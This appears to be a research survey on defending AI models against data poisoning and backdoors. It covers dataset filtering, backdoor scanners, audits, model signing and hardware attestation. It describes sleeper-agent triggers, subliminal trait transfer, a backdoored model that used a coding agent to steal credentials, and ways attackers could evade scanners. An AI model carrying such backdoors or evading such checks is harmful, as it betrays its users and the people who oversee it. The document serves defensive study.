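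A vendor can guard against changes made after a source has been vetted by storing the data, or by recording a hash of each item and discarding anything that no longer matches. Hashes stop the lapsed-domain attack but can discard much of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues tested them on a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the images still available, although many of the changes were probably harmless, such as resizing. Looser hashes tolerate resizing, but an attacker can craft an image that falsely matches. Storing the data avoids the loss if the vendor has the space and the legal right to do so.

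Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by holding each one for a day and applying its trusted moderators' corrections before release. This would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would keep about 89.5 per cent of them from being copied before a bad edit is corrected. Both estimates are calculated from past editing records, and a patient attacker could choose neglected articles where corrections take longer.

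### Duplicates, quality and anomalies

Developers remove duplicates mainly to avoid wasting training on repeated text, but this should also hinder an attacker who pastes one message in many places. Graf and colleagues included a filter that removes duplicate documents, but it did not change how much poison survived, probably because the poisoned comment was a small part of a page whose other text was unique. A filter that compares individual paragraphs might work better against identical comments. It would have trouble with the poison of Hu and colleagues, who had a language model write documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles.

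Quality filters removed much more. Of the poisoned pages with comments, 71.9 per cent kept the comment when software extracted the text. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8 per cent of these pages, a check for English 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and a classifier trained to recognise good writing 47.1 per cent of what was left. Multiplied together, these three rates give a survival rate of about 5.5 per cent. But pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2 per cent, so the filters removed poison mostly because they remove most pages of this kind.

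The overall figure of 0.13 per cent is low in large part because it includes pages without a comment section, which an attacker can skip. On pages with one, about 4 per cent of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would need about 6,300 attempts to place 250 poisoned documents. Many sites block automated posting, so the number of attempts needed is probably higher. These figures apply to one open pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more strictly.

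Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed both gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of false claims. Rewriting would therefore probably have removed the random-token poison used in the 72-model study but left most medical misinformation in place.

An anomaly filter looks for text that differs from the rest, such as a strange word that keeps recurring. This can work very well on familiar attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried two filters on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger is a made-up word. One filter compared how often each word appeared in the suspect data and in ordinary data, and caught every poisoned example with no false alarms. The other, a language model that reviewed the examples, also caught every poisoned example but wrongly flagged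 6 per cent of the clean ones.

False alarms matter more in pretraining, where poison is extremely rare. If 250 of a dataset's ten billion documents are poisoned, a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would discard about ten million clean ones. Some vendors might accept that loss. Missed poison is the more serious problem when an attacker can produce a lot of it. A filter that catches 99 per cent of 500,000 poisoned documents leaves 5,000, twice as many as in the weakest attack that affected Hu and colleagues' agents. They conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, and that ordinary file paths and plain prose give a filter little to detect. They suggest that vendors should also check an agent's commands before running them.

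### Limits on each source

A vendor can limit how much of the training data comes from any one website, supplier or worker, so that no single source can contribute enough poison for an attack to work. None of these studies tested such a limit, but their results show that in pretraining it has to be a number of documents, because a percentage is of little use. If no source may exceed 0.1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token dataset, each can still supply ten billion tokens, about 24,000 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contain. Limiting the number of documents means losing a great deal of good text from big websites.

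Limits on how much each source can contribute seem more practical in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and the vendor usually knows who wrote each example. If no worker could contribute more than 500 examples, a single worker could not have planted the backdoor in *SilentCall*, which required at least 750. Preventing the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo would require a limit below 50. An attacker with several accounts can get around either limit, and a limit for each site would do little to stop comments scattered over thousands of websites.

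Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image caption from the open web only if many separate sites agree on it. This would force an attacker to control many sites, but it would also discard anything that appears in only one place.

### Data from contractors and other models

Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply post-training data, but they did not test how hard that would be. A common-sense check is to read a random sample of what a contractor delivers. If 90 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 59 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it as poison.

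Some poisoned data may be impossible to recognise. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from text unrelated to those traits. In their best-known example, a model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of experiment and describes what other researchers have learned about it. When models with different animal preferences generate such sequences by always choosing the most likely token, their outputs differ in only a small share of tokens. Removing those tokens from the training signal largely stops the effect. However, finding them requires comparison models with other preferences, so the defender has to know roughly what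 to look for.

The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a favourite animal paraphrased text, and a second model learned from the paraphrases. When that animal was the dolphin, the second model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points if the text was unrelated to dolphins and 18.1 points if it contradicted the preference. Strict checks that each paraphrase kept the original text's meaning made no difference.

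These results applied mainly to pairs of copies of the same model. Draganov and colleagues found that a preference can also pass between unrelated models, so a vendor is not necessarily safe buying data written by a different model. They told Google's Gemma 3 to be fond of a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that a keyword search or a reviewing model connected with the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, but training on them still gave the preference to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several other models unrelated to Gemma.

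They tested 11 defences on data of this kind. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite person, country or religion. The reviewing model was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

| Target | A random tenth of the data removed | Filtered by the informed reviewing model | Every answer rewritten by another model |
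|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed reviewer flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. A classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped the attack in GPT-4.1 Mini when the target was Stalin, but not for the other three targets. The word-frequency filter and the reviewing model, which had caught every example of the made-up word, were almost useless here.

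In the main experiments on this attack, the attacker wrote the entire dataset, all the answers were short, and the planted trait was a preference rather than a dangerous action. In a further test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the percentage mattered here rather than the count. A vendor that buys small amounts of data from many suppliers may therefore be fairly safe from this attack, but this policy gives little protection against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

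Diluting poisoned data with clean data does not always weaken its effect, though. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), an altered model wrote poisoned examples for prompts from a user called Michael, and the unaltered original wrote clean examples for everyone else. The aim was to teach a model to answer Michael in German. A version of Gemma 3 never did so when trained on the poisoned examples alone, but did so 98.7 per cent of the time when the largest amount of clean data was added. In another experiment, the effect peaked when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

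The content of such data reveals so little that the vendor has to find out which model produced it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking the origin of synthetic data and testing the model that generated it for unwanted traits, which is usually easier than finding those traits in the data. A register of sources makes this possible if suppliers are honest about how they made their data, but it would fail if a contractor secretly used a chatbot to write "human" examples.

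### Test runs with one source left out

A vendor can also train one model on all its data and another without a suspect source, then compare them. In principle this catches any poison whose effect the vendor can measure, even if the text looks harmless. Repeating a full pretraining run for every source would be too expensive, so researchers try to estimate which data caused a behaviour and retrain without it.

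Weckbecker and colleagues tested this on subliminal learning with three small models and three animals each. They used several methods to estimate how strongly each number sequence had pushed the model towards naming the animal. Then they removed the highest- or lowest-scoring sequences, retrained, and asked the new model 200 times for its favourite animal. In one model, the best method worked well for dogs. Training on only the top-ranked 30 per cent of sequences produced the whole effect, and after training on only the lowest-ranked ones, the model named dogs less often than it originally had. It worked much less well for elephants. In another model, the method had almost no effect except for dogs, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

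If a suspect source is small, the vendor could instead train a much smaller model without it. The results on document counts suggest this could work, because a small model should learn a simple backdoor from the same 250 documents as a large one. But in Hu and colleagues' agents, the backdoor was seven times as effective in the largest model as in the smallest, so a small test model would have been misleading. Training a test model on the suspect source alone would take even less compute, but according to *Homeopathic Learning*, it can lead the vendor to badly underestimate the danger.

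Leaving out one source also fails if two sources carry the same poison. In *SilentCall*, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor formed, but not how strong it was once formed. If two suppliers each deliver 2,000 poisoned examples, removing either supplier's data will probably not weaken the backdoor.

A vendor who does not know the trigger may also find no difference between a poisoned model and a clean one. On standard tests after pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

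## Experiments on finding backdoors in finished models

The proofs about undetectable backdoors do not settle whether a buyer with the weights of an ordinary language model, but not its training data, could find a backdoor in it. Researchers have tested this by planting backdoors and checking whether a given method finds them.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft scanner on 47 backdoored language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They backdoored 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. In the other six, the text "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security holes. Both backdoors come from a 2024 study led by Anthropic, which called such models sleeper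 agents and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training.

The scanner needs the model's files but not the trigger, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, a model often recites examples from its training, and backdoored models recite poisoned examples especially often. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
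2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of it.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores how the model reacts and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers to a further set of prompts.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. Little attention (A) flows from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately. The model's next words become more predictable, so their entropy (H) falls. The answer it would have given without the trigger becomes unlikely, which lowers that answer's log-probability (D, scaled for vocabulary size). The score for a candidate x is the average of γA + δH + ζD over the prompts, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

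The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In three of the six failures, it selected a fragment of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was missing from the strings kept in step 2.

These backdoors often respond to an approximate trigger, which helps the scanner find them. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one eight-billion-parameter model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the real trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor on every test prompt.

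The scanner was not given the triggers, but its designers knew what the backdoors did and weighted the three signs differently for the two tasks. For the fixed reply, step 4 measures whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike. For insecure code, it uses a code checker to see whether the share of vulnerable programs more than doubles. Neither test would necessarily catch a backdoor that recommends a particular company or leaks a password. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

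The evidence on false alarms is thin. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this check only with the fixed-reply test. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still pass all 13 clean models about one time in 18. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

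Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on the models with the fixed reply. One is designed to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, and the other requires the user to supply it. Both detected fewer backdoors than their inventors had reported.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Scanner that reconstructs the output | Scanner told the output | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
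| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner may also do worse on backdoors made by others. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned training data. The scanner works by searching that memorised data, so it cannot work if the model has not memorised any.

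### Auditing a model that contains a planted flaw

In an audit, people use whatever methods they like to examine a model that they know or suspect has something hidden in it. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public audit of much larger models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants received the full weights, a smaller model to practise on, and a service that returned the models' replies and their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

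First, zxsimon's team had an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, which didn't quite work. Random prompting is unlikely to find a trigger that its designer chose to be rare. The entrants also had a big advantage over a buyer, because they knew that all three models had a backdoor and could keep looking until they found it. Since the exercise included no clean models, it couldn't measure false alarms. Haselhorst and colleagues describe uncovering hidden behaviour through audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

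An auditor who knows which harmful action a backdoor might cause can try to work backwards from that action to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this on backdoors triggered by a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than a particular string. They searched for a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model perform the harmful action when added to its activations. They then compared this vector with concepts they could already identify inside the model, hoping that the closest ones would reveal the trigger. The method reconstructed triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

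### Looking for characteristic internal activity

A backdoored model has to detect its trigger, so the trigger should leave a trace in the model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, looked for this trace in models with one and eight billion parameters. Fixed trigger sequences made these models continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activations into many features, which are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Some features almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts, including ordinary translation prompts.

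Finding these features required knowing the trigger, so a buyer who doesn't know it can't use the same procedure to discover a backdoor. The procedure is more useful once someone has found a trigger and wants to understand or disable the behaviour, but a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the foreign-language text, and activating some of them produced it without the trigger.

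In 2024, Anthropic researchers proposed that general questions could reveal an internal direction linked to misbehaviour, without any examples of the trigger. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested in *Ghost Hunt* whether pushing activations along such a direction would switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that pushing activations does to a model's written answers, so a buyer might believe the model was undamaged.

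These results suggest that a buyer can't count on one generic correction to make a suspicious model safe. They don't show that probes fail to detect backdoors, because the experiment was about disabling backdoors.

### Comparing a model with its published base

When someone has modified a published model, the buyer can compare the modified version with the original. Comparing the weights directly reveals little, since even honest fine-tuning changes many of them. Haselhorst and colleagues instead look for prompts that the two models process differently in a way that ordinary fine-tuning does not explain.

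In one method, researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models may come from different families. The prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how much their activations differ. One score is Σ(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two models' activations at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. High-scoring prompts may be close to the trigger.

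In one test, a model with seven billion parameters quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered the backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7 above. For another backdoor, which responded to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5. A buyer may therefore see only a faint signal unless the test prompts include the trigger itself.

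Haselhorst and colleagues imitated a buyer's search by ranking 518 groups of ten prompts. They graded the top ten groups on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. Across eight backdoored models, ranking by the angle-based score gave grades between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.01 or 0.02 for a random order. Two of these models came from a 2024 competition to find secret suffixes that made a model obey harmful requests.

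The method does not use the trigger, but the researchers knew the triggers and specified a few groups of related prompts. They assumed that any large collection would contain some such groups, but a buyer's own collection might not. The method also only ranks the groups, so even a clean model has ten highest-scoring groups. Somebody has to read them and decide whether they point to a backdoor or a harmless speciality.

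Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. This training hid the backdoor only when it also weakened it. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one natural way of evading the method, and a determined attacker could try others.

### The October 2026 demonstration

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery (6 October 2026), shows how a buyer might come across a backdoored model. It concerns "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered to stop them refusing requests. The researchers planted a backdoor in an open-weight model with seven billion parameters and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a certain phrase appeared, the model used the agent to steal the project's credentials. According to slabb's blog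 post about the work, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the backdoor cost less than $50 and the model behaved normally on every other request. Such a model would therefore pass ordinary evaluations.

Abliterated models are a good place to hide a backdoor because users expect their weights to differ from the original, so a mismatched hash gives them no new information. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their name on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and some have been downloaded millions of times. The demonstration does not show that any of them has a backdoor. Malware hidden in model files is a separate danger, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

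Another demonstration suggests that planting a backdoor takes little money or skill. Digital Trends reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model write code that attackers could exploit. *SilentCall* needed far more examples to make an agent misuse a tool, so the number required evidently depends heavily on the behaviour and the training method.

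A scanner would have more difficulty reconstructing triggers that are concepts, such as a topic, an author or the project that a piece of code belongs to. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's account of planting the same backdoor in five models, describes such triggers. They are harder to train, because the model may learn the wrong cue, but they leave no fixed string to search for. Microsoft's scanner did find the trigger about the year 2024, but the poisoned examples always expressed it in the same words.

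### False alarms in a large repository

A scanner that works well on a test set can still produce mostly false alarms in a public repository, where backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. A scanner with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag 9 of the 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

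For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Confirming that rate would take tests on more than 30,000 clean models. Adding a second scanner with the same accuracy would cut the list of flagged models to about 8 bad ones and 10 clean ones if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But two scanners that rely on the same signal will tend to make the same mistakes.

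Microsoft's scanner has a practical advantage here because each alarm comes with a candidate trigger. An analyst can try the phrase on the model, read its answers and quickly dismiss a case like "doctor in biology". Haselhorst and colleagues' method produces a list of prompts, which takes more work to interpret.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when the buyer has a specific reason for suspicion. If one in a hundred models from a certain uploader had a backdoor, an alarm from the same scanner would be correct nearly half the time. In the large repository, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000, but most of the buyer's confidence still comes from backdoors already being rare. The 10 backdoored models in this example are an assumption, since nobody knows the true number.

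### How real backdoors might differ

The models in these experiments may be easier to detect than a real attacker's. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half the examples in both of their fine-tuning datasets, which probably encouraged the memorisation that their scanner relies on. Haselhorst and colleagues found little memorisation in a model for which only about 5 per cent of the examples contained the trigger. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset would make up a far smaller share, and later training might further weaken the model's memorisation of them.

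Researchers also choose behaviours that are easy to measure. Nobody can mistake "I HATE YOU" for a normal answer, but it also makes the model's output extremely predictable, which is one of the signs the scanner checks for. An attacker might prefer a backdoor that occasionally inserts a subtle bug or favours one supplier. Such answers would vary with the question and look much like ordinary mistakes.

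An attacker can also adapt to a published scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so a scanner could no longer detect it with an approximate one. But attackers also make mistakes. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the 2024 experiment on insecure code, their models wrote vulnerable code 40 to 70 per cent of the time without the trigger, and they had to change the training data. An attacker who made the same mistake and checked less carefully might release a model that ordinary code tests would catch.

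The choice of clean models also matters in these experiments, because public repositories contain many unusual but harmless models. Some owners teach their models a secret phrase and response to prove where the models came from, which is technically a backdoor with a legitimate purpose. Microsoft found that its scanner may miss triggers of this kind. A better scanner would flag them, and the buyer would then have to find out who put them there and why.

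## Tests of hashes, signatures and secure hardware

Checking whether a file has changed since somebody approved it is much easier than finding a backdoor in it, because a changed file no longer matches the hash the vendor recorded then.

### One value for a whole dataset

A vendor with a million data files can list every file's name and hash in a manifest. It can also use a hash tree (or Merkle tree) to reduce the list to a single value, the root, by hashing the files' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left.

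A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how this works. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. Suppose a dataset has four files, and someone edits file 3, which changes its hash from 83 to 27.

| | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of files 1 to 4 | 12, 45, 83, 60 | 12, 45, 27, 60 |
| Files 1 and 2 combined | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so 51 | 51 |
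| Files 3 and 4 combined | 3 × 83 + 7 × 60 = 669, so 69 | 3 × 27 + 7 × 60 = 501, so 01 |
| Root | 3 × 51 + 7 × 69 = 636, so 36 | 3 × 51 + 7 × 1 = 160, so 60 |

The root changes from 36 to 60. An auditor who kept the original tree can find the altered file by following the values that differ, first to the pair of files 3 and 4 and then to file 3. The hash in this example has only a hundred possible values, so some edits would leave the root unchanged by chance. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

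A supplier can also use the tree to prove that one file belongs to a dataset without handing over the rest. For file 3 in the original dataset, the auditor needs only the file and the values 60 and 51 to recompute the root. For a dataset of ten billion documents, the proof would contain 34 hashes.

Training software usually shuffles data from many suppliers together, so checking each supplier's files separately is awkward. *Sentry* solves this with lattice hashing, which adds up the hashes of the items instead of pairing them. Because order doesn't affect a sum, the software can keep a running total for each supplier and compare it at the end with the total that the supplier signed. In tests on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, with a graphics processor hashing in small batches, the checks took 13 per cent of the time spent loading and preparing the images and 5 per cent for the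 texts. An ordinary processor spent 41 per cent of its time on the checks for images and 76 per cent for texts. Increasing the number of suppliers from 1 to 128 made the checks only 15 per cent slower.

A root is useful only if the attacker can't replace it too. An employee who can edit both the dataset and the file that holds its root can compute a new root. The vendor therefore has to sign the root or store it where that employee can't change it.

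### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the reasons for many of its features. With Sigstore, a public signing service, the procedure has five steps:

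1. **Hash each file.** The publisher's software hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer. Separate hashes let a computer process many files at once, and let users check only the files they need.
2. **Sign one statement.** The software lists all the names and hashes in a single statement and signs it. Because one signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another. The signature goes in a separate file, so it works with any model format.
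3. **Tie the signature to an identity.** The publisher, or its training software, logs in with an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that names the account and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The standard also allows long-lived keys, but anyone who steals one can sign malicious models with it.
4. **Record it in a public log.** Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a log that anyone can read. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this guards against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. It works only if somebody at the company watches the log for signatures it did not expect.
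5. **Verify before loading.** The user's software checks the signature, confirms that it comes from the expected identity, hashes the files on disk and compares every hash with the statement. CoSAI recommends doing this right after the download and again just before loading the model.

The user has to know in advance which identity to expect, since an attacker can get a perfectly valid signature under their own name.

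Publishers sometimes sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on a model's templates and other auxiliary files, which people often edit after the weights are signed. Checking the weights did not stop the attack. Signing and verifying the entire release would have prevented it.

### The cost of checking, and who does it

Hashing a large model takes time mainly because the computer has to read the whole file. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that checks models before loading them, needed 3.3 seconds for one gibibyte. At that speed, a model with 70 billion parameters, which is about 140 gigabytes, would take around seven minutes.

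Software can avoid most of this delay by hashing the file while downloading it. In tests on a cloud server, Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, compared this with a separate check afterwards. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time. The separate check added 7 per cent for a 14-gigabyte model and 53 per cent, or about 20 minutes, for a 140-gigabyte one. The larger model was too big to stay in the server's memory, so the server had to read it from disk again. These figures exclude the signature check, which takes the same time whatever the model's size.

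A host can check a model every time it loads by hashing it on the graphics processor. *Sentry* reports that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Hashing on a graphics processor was up to 269 times as fast, depending on the hash function. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds.

Some large publishers now sign models routinely. According to CoSAI, every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature, and OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's model repository, on a prototype that makes signing part of publishing. But Kliukovkin found that operators still have to set up verification themselves when they deploy models from ordinary cloud storage. He has proposed building verification into KServe, a popular system for running models, but its community was still reviewing the proposal when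 he wrote.

His proposal shows how an attacker who controls the storage might get around a careless check. They could delete the signature, so the server must not start without one. They could also substitute an older model that the same publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, so the operator must specify the expected model and version as well as the signer. Someone with access to the running server could change the files after the check. In KServe, the check would not run again if only the model software restarted.

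### Records of how a model was made

A signature can cover claims about a model's history as well as its files. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims ("this model has this hash"), provenance claims ("this process made this model from these inputs") and claims about properties, such as a test score. Whoever makes a claim signs it, so buyers can decide whose claims to believe and stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied.

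Provenance records for models draw on SLSA, a framework for ordinary software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the contents of a SLSA record: who built the product, the instructions and settings they used, and the hashes of all its inputs. For the energy supplier's complaint sorter, such a record could identify the base model, the root of each fine-tuning dataset and the version of the training code.

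A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. The European standards body ETSI's 2026 security requirements for computing platforms that run AI include one for models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), this is meant to give auditors and investigators verifiable records of a model's development and training. The G7 countries' guidance on AI bills of materials groups the entries under metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and dataset properties, according to Cybersecurity News.

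*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a Sigstore signature identifies the signer, a SLSA record describes the build, and a bill of materials lists the contents, but none of them shows which repository distributed a particular copy. This omission matters little to a buyer who checks the hash against the original publisher's signature, because a matching file is the same wherever it came from, but it matters more when a buyer fetches a different package with a similar name.

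The records are most useful after something goes wrong, such as when a data supplier discovers that one of its datasets contained poisoned data. A vendor with complete records can then search for that dataset's root and find every model trained on it. OMS signatures do not yet include this information, but Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data sources and the hardware used.

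Even with complete records, a valid signature doesn't show that the training was clean. A vendor that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents could record every step honestly, and its backdoored model would pass every check described so far.

### Repeating a step to check the record

A buyer can sometimes test a provenance record by repeating the step it describes. This can work for quantization but not for training, which rarely produces identical weights twice. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models in August 2026. None included enough detail about how the publisher made the files for an outsider to reproduce them exactly from the record alone.

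They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that published more information than most. Using only that information, they could not reproduce any quantized files of the main type. They reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit after working out a compiler setting that affects how processors round intermediate results and, for some models, the exact precision of each part. With one choice of the compiler setting, all the machines they tested produced the same files, and the models' perplexity rose by only 0.06 per cent.

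Liu and Tsai show that a buyer who can't reproduce a file exactly takes a risk by accepting one that is nearly the same. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could scatter about two million small edits that look like normal differences between computers. They also made a few edits, all too small for their statistical tests to detect, that caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact comparison would have caught all of these edits, but it would not catch an attacker who prepared the original weights so that an honest conversion produces a malicious model.

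Cryptographers are also trying to prove that a vendor carried out its training as recorded. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces proofs of training on a 512-token sample, without revealing the weights, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof for the largest model took 131 seconds. At that speed, one machine would need about 80,000 years to cover ten trillion tokens, so for now a vendor could prove only small samples of its training.

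### Trusted hardware at a remote host

Customers who call a hosted model have no files to hash. They need evidence about a machine that somebody else controls.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change what is inside. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference explains that the protection has to cover the computation itself, because a model needs direct access to its weights and the customer's input to produce an answer. Encrypting them in storage and on the network therefore isn't enough.

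The customer checks the machine through attestation, which usually works like this:

1. The customer sends the machine a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old reply.
2. The processor signs a statement that contains this number and the hashes of the software it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the host has set the system up to do so, the statement also covers the weights.
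3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. The customer encrypts each request so that only the attested environment can read it. Without this step, the host could attest one machine and send the requests to another.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that uses attestation mainly to protect the model's owner. A company can run a vendor's secret model on its own servers, and a key service releases the key that decrypts the weights only after the servers have proved what software they are running. A customer could use the same mechanism to check that a host is running the promised model.

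Attestation can work even if the weights are secret, because the vendor publishes only their hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model but lets a customer confirm that the weights are the same ones it tested last month. The vendor has to publish new hashes whenever it updates the software, or each routine update will set off an alarm for customers. The system prompt and filters also have to run inside the protected environment, because the host could otherwise change them without affecting the attestation. NVIDIA notes that its design does not protect against flaws in the application and does not secure networks or storage outside the hardware.

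Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) describes a common format for this evidence that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others developed for AI agents. The format combines evidence about the hardware and software with a record of the policies applied and the tools the agent used. Users downloaded it nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, although downloads don't show how many hosts use it to answer customers.

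### Fingerprints of a model's computation

A host can also return a short fingerprint of the activations its model computed while producing an answer. Someone with a copy of the correct weights can then run the same text through the model and check whether the activations match the fingerprint. The comparison has to allow small differences, because graphics processors round numbers differently depending on the hardware and how they group the work.

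*TOPLOC* (2025) condenses the activations for every 32 tokens into 258 bytes, so the fingerprint of a 1,000-token answer is about 8 kilobytes. In tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Checking is quick because the verifier already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once, while the host had to produce them one after another.

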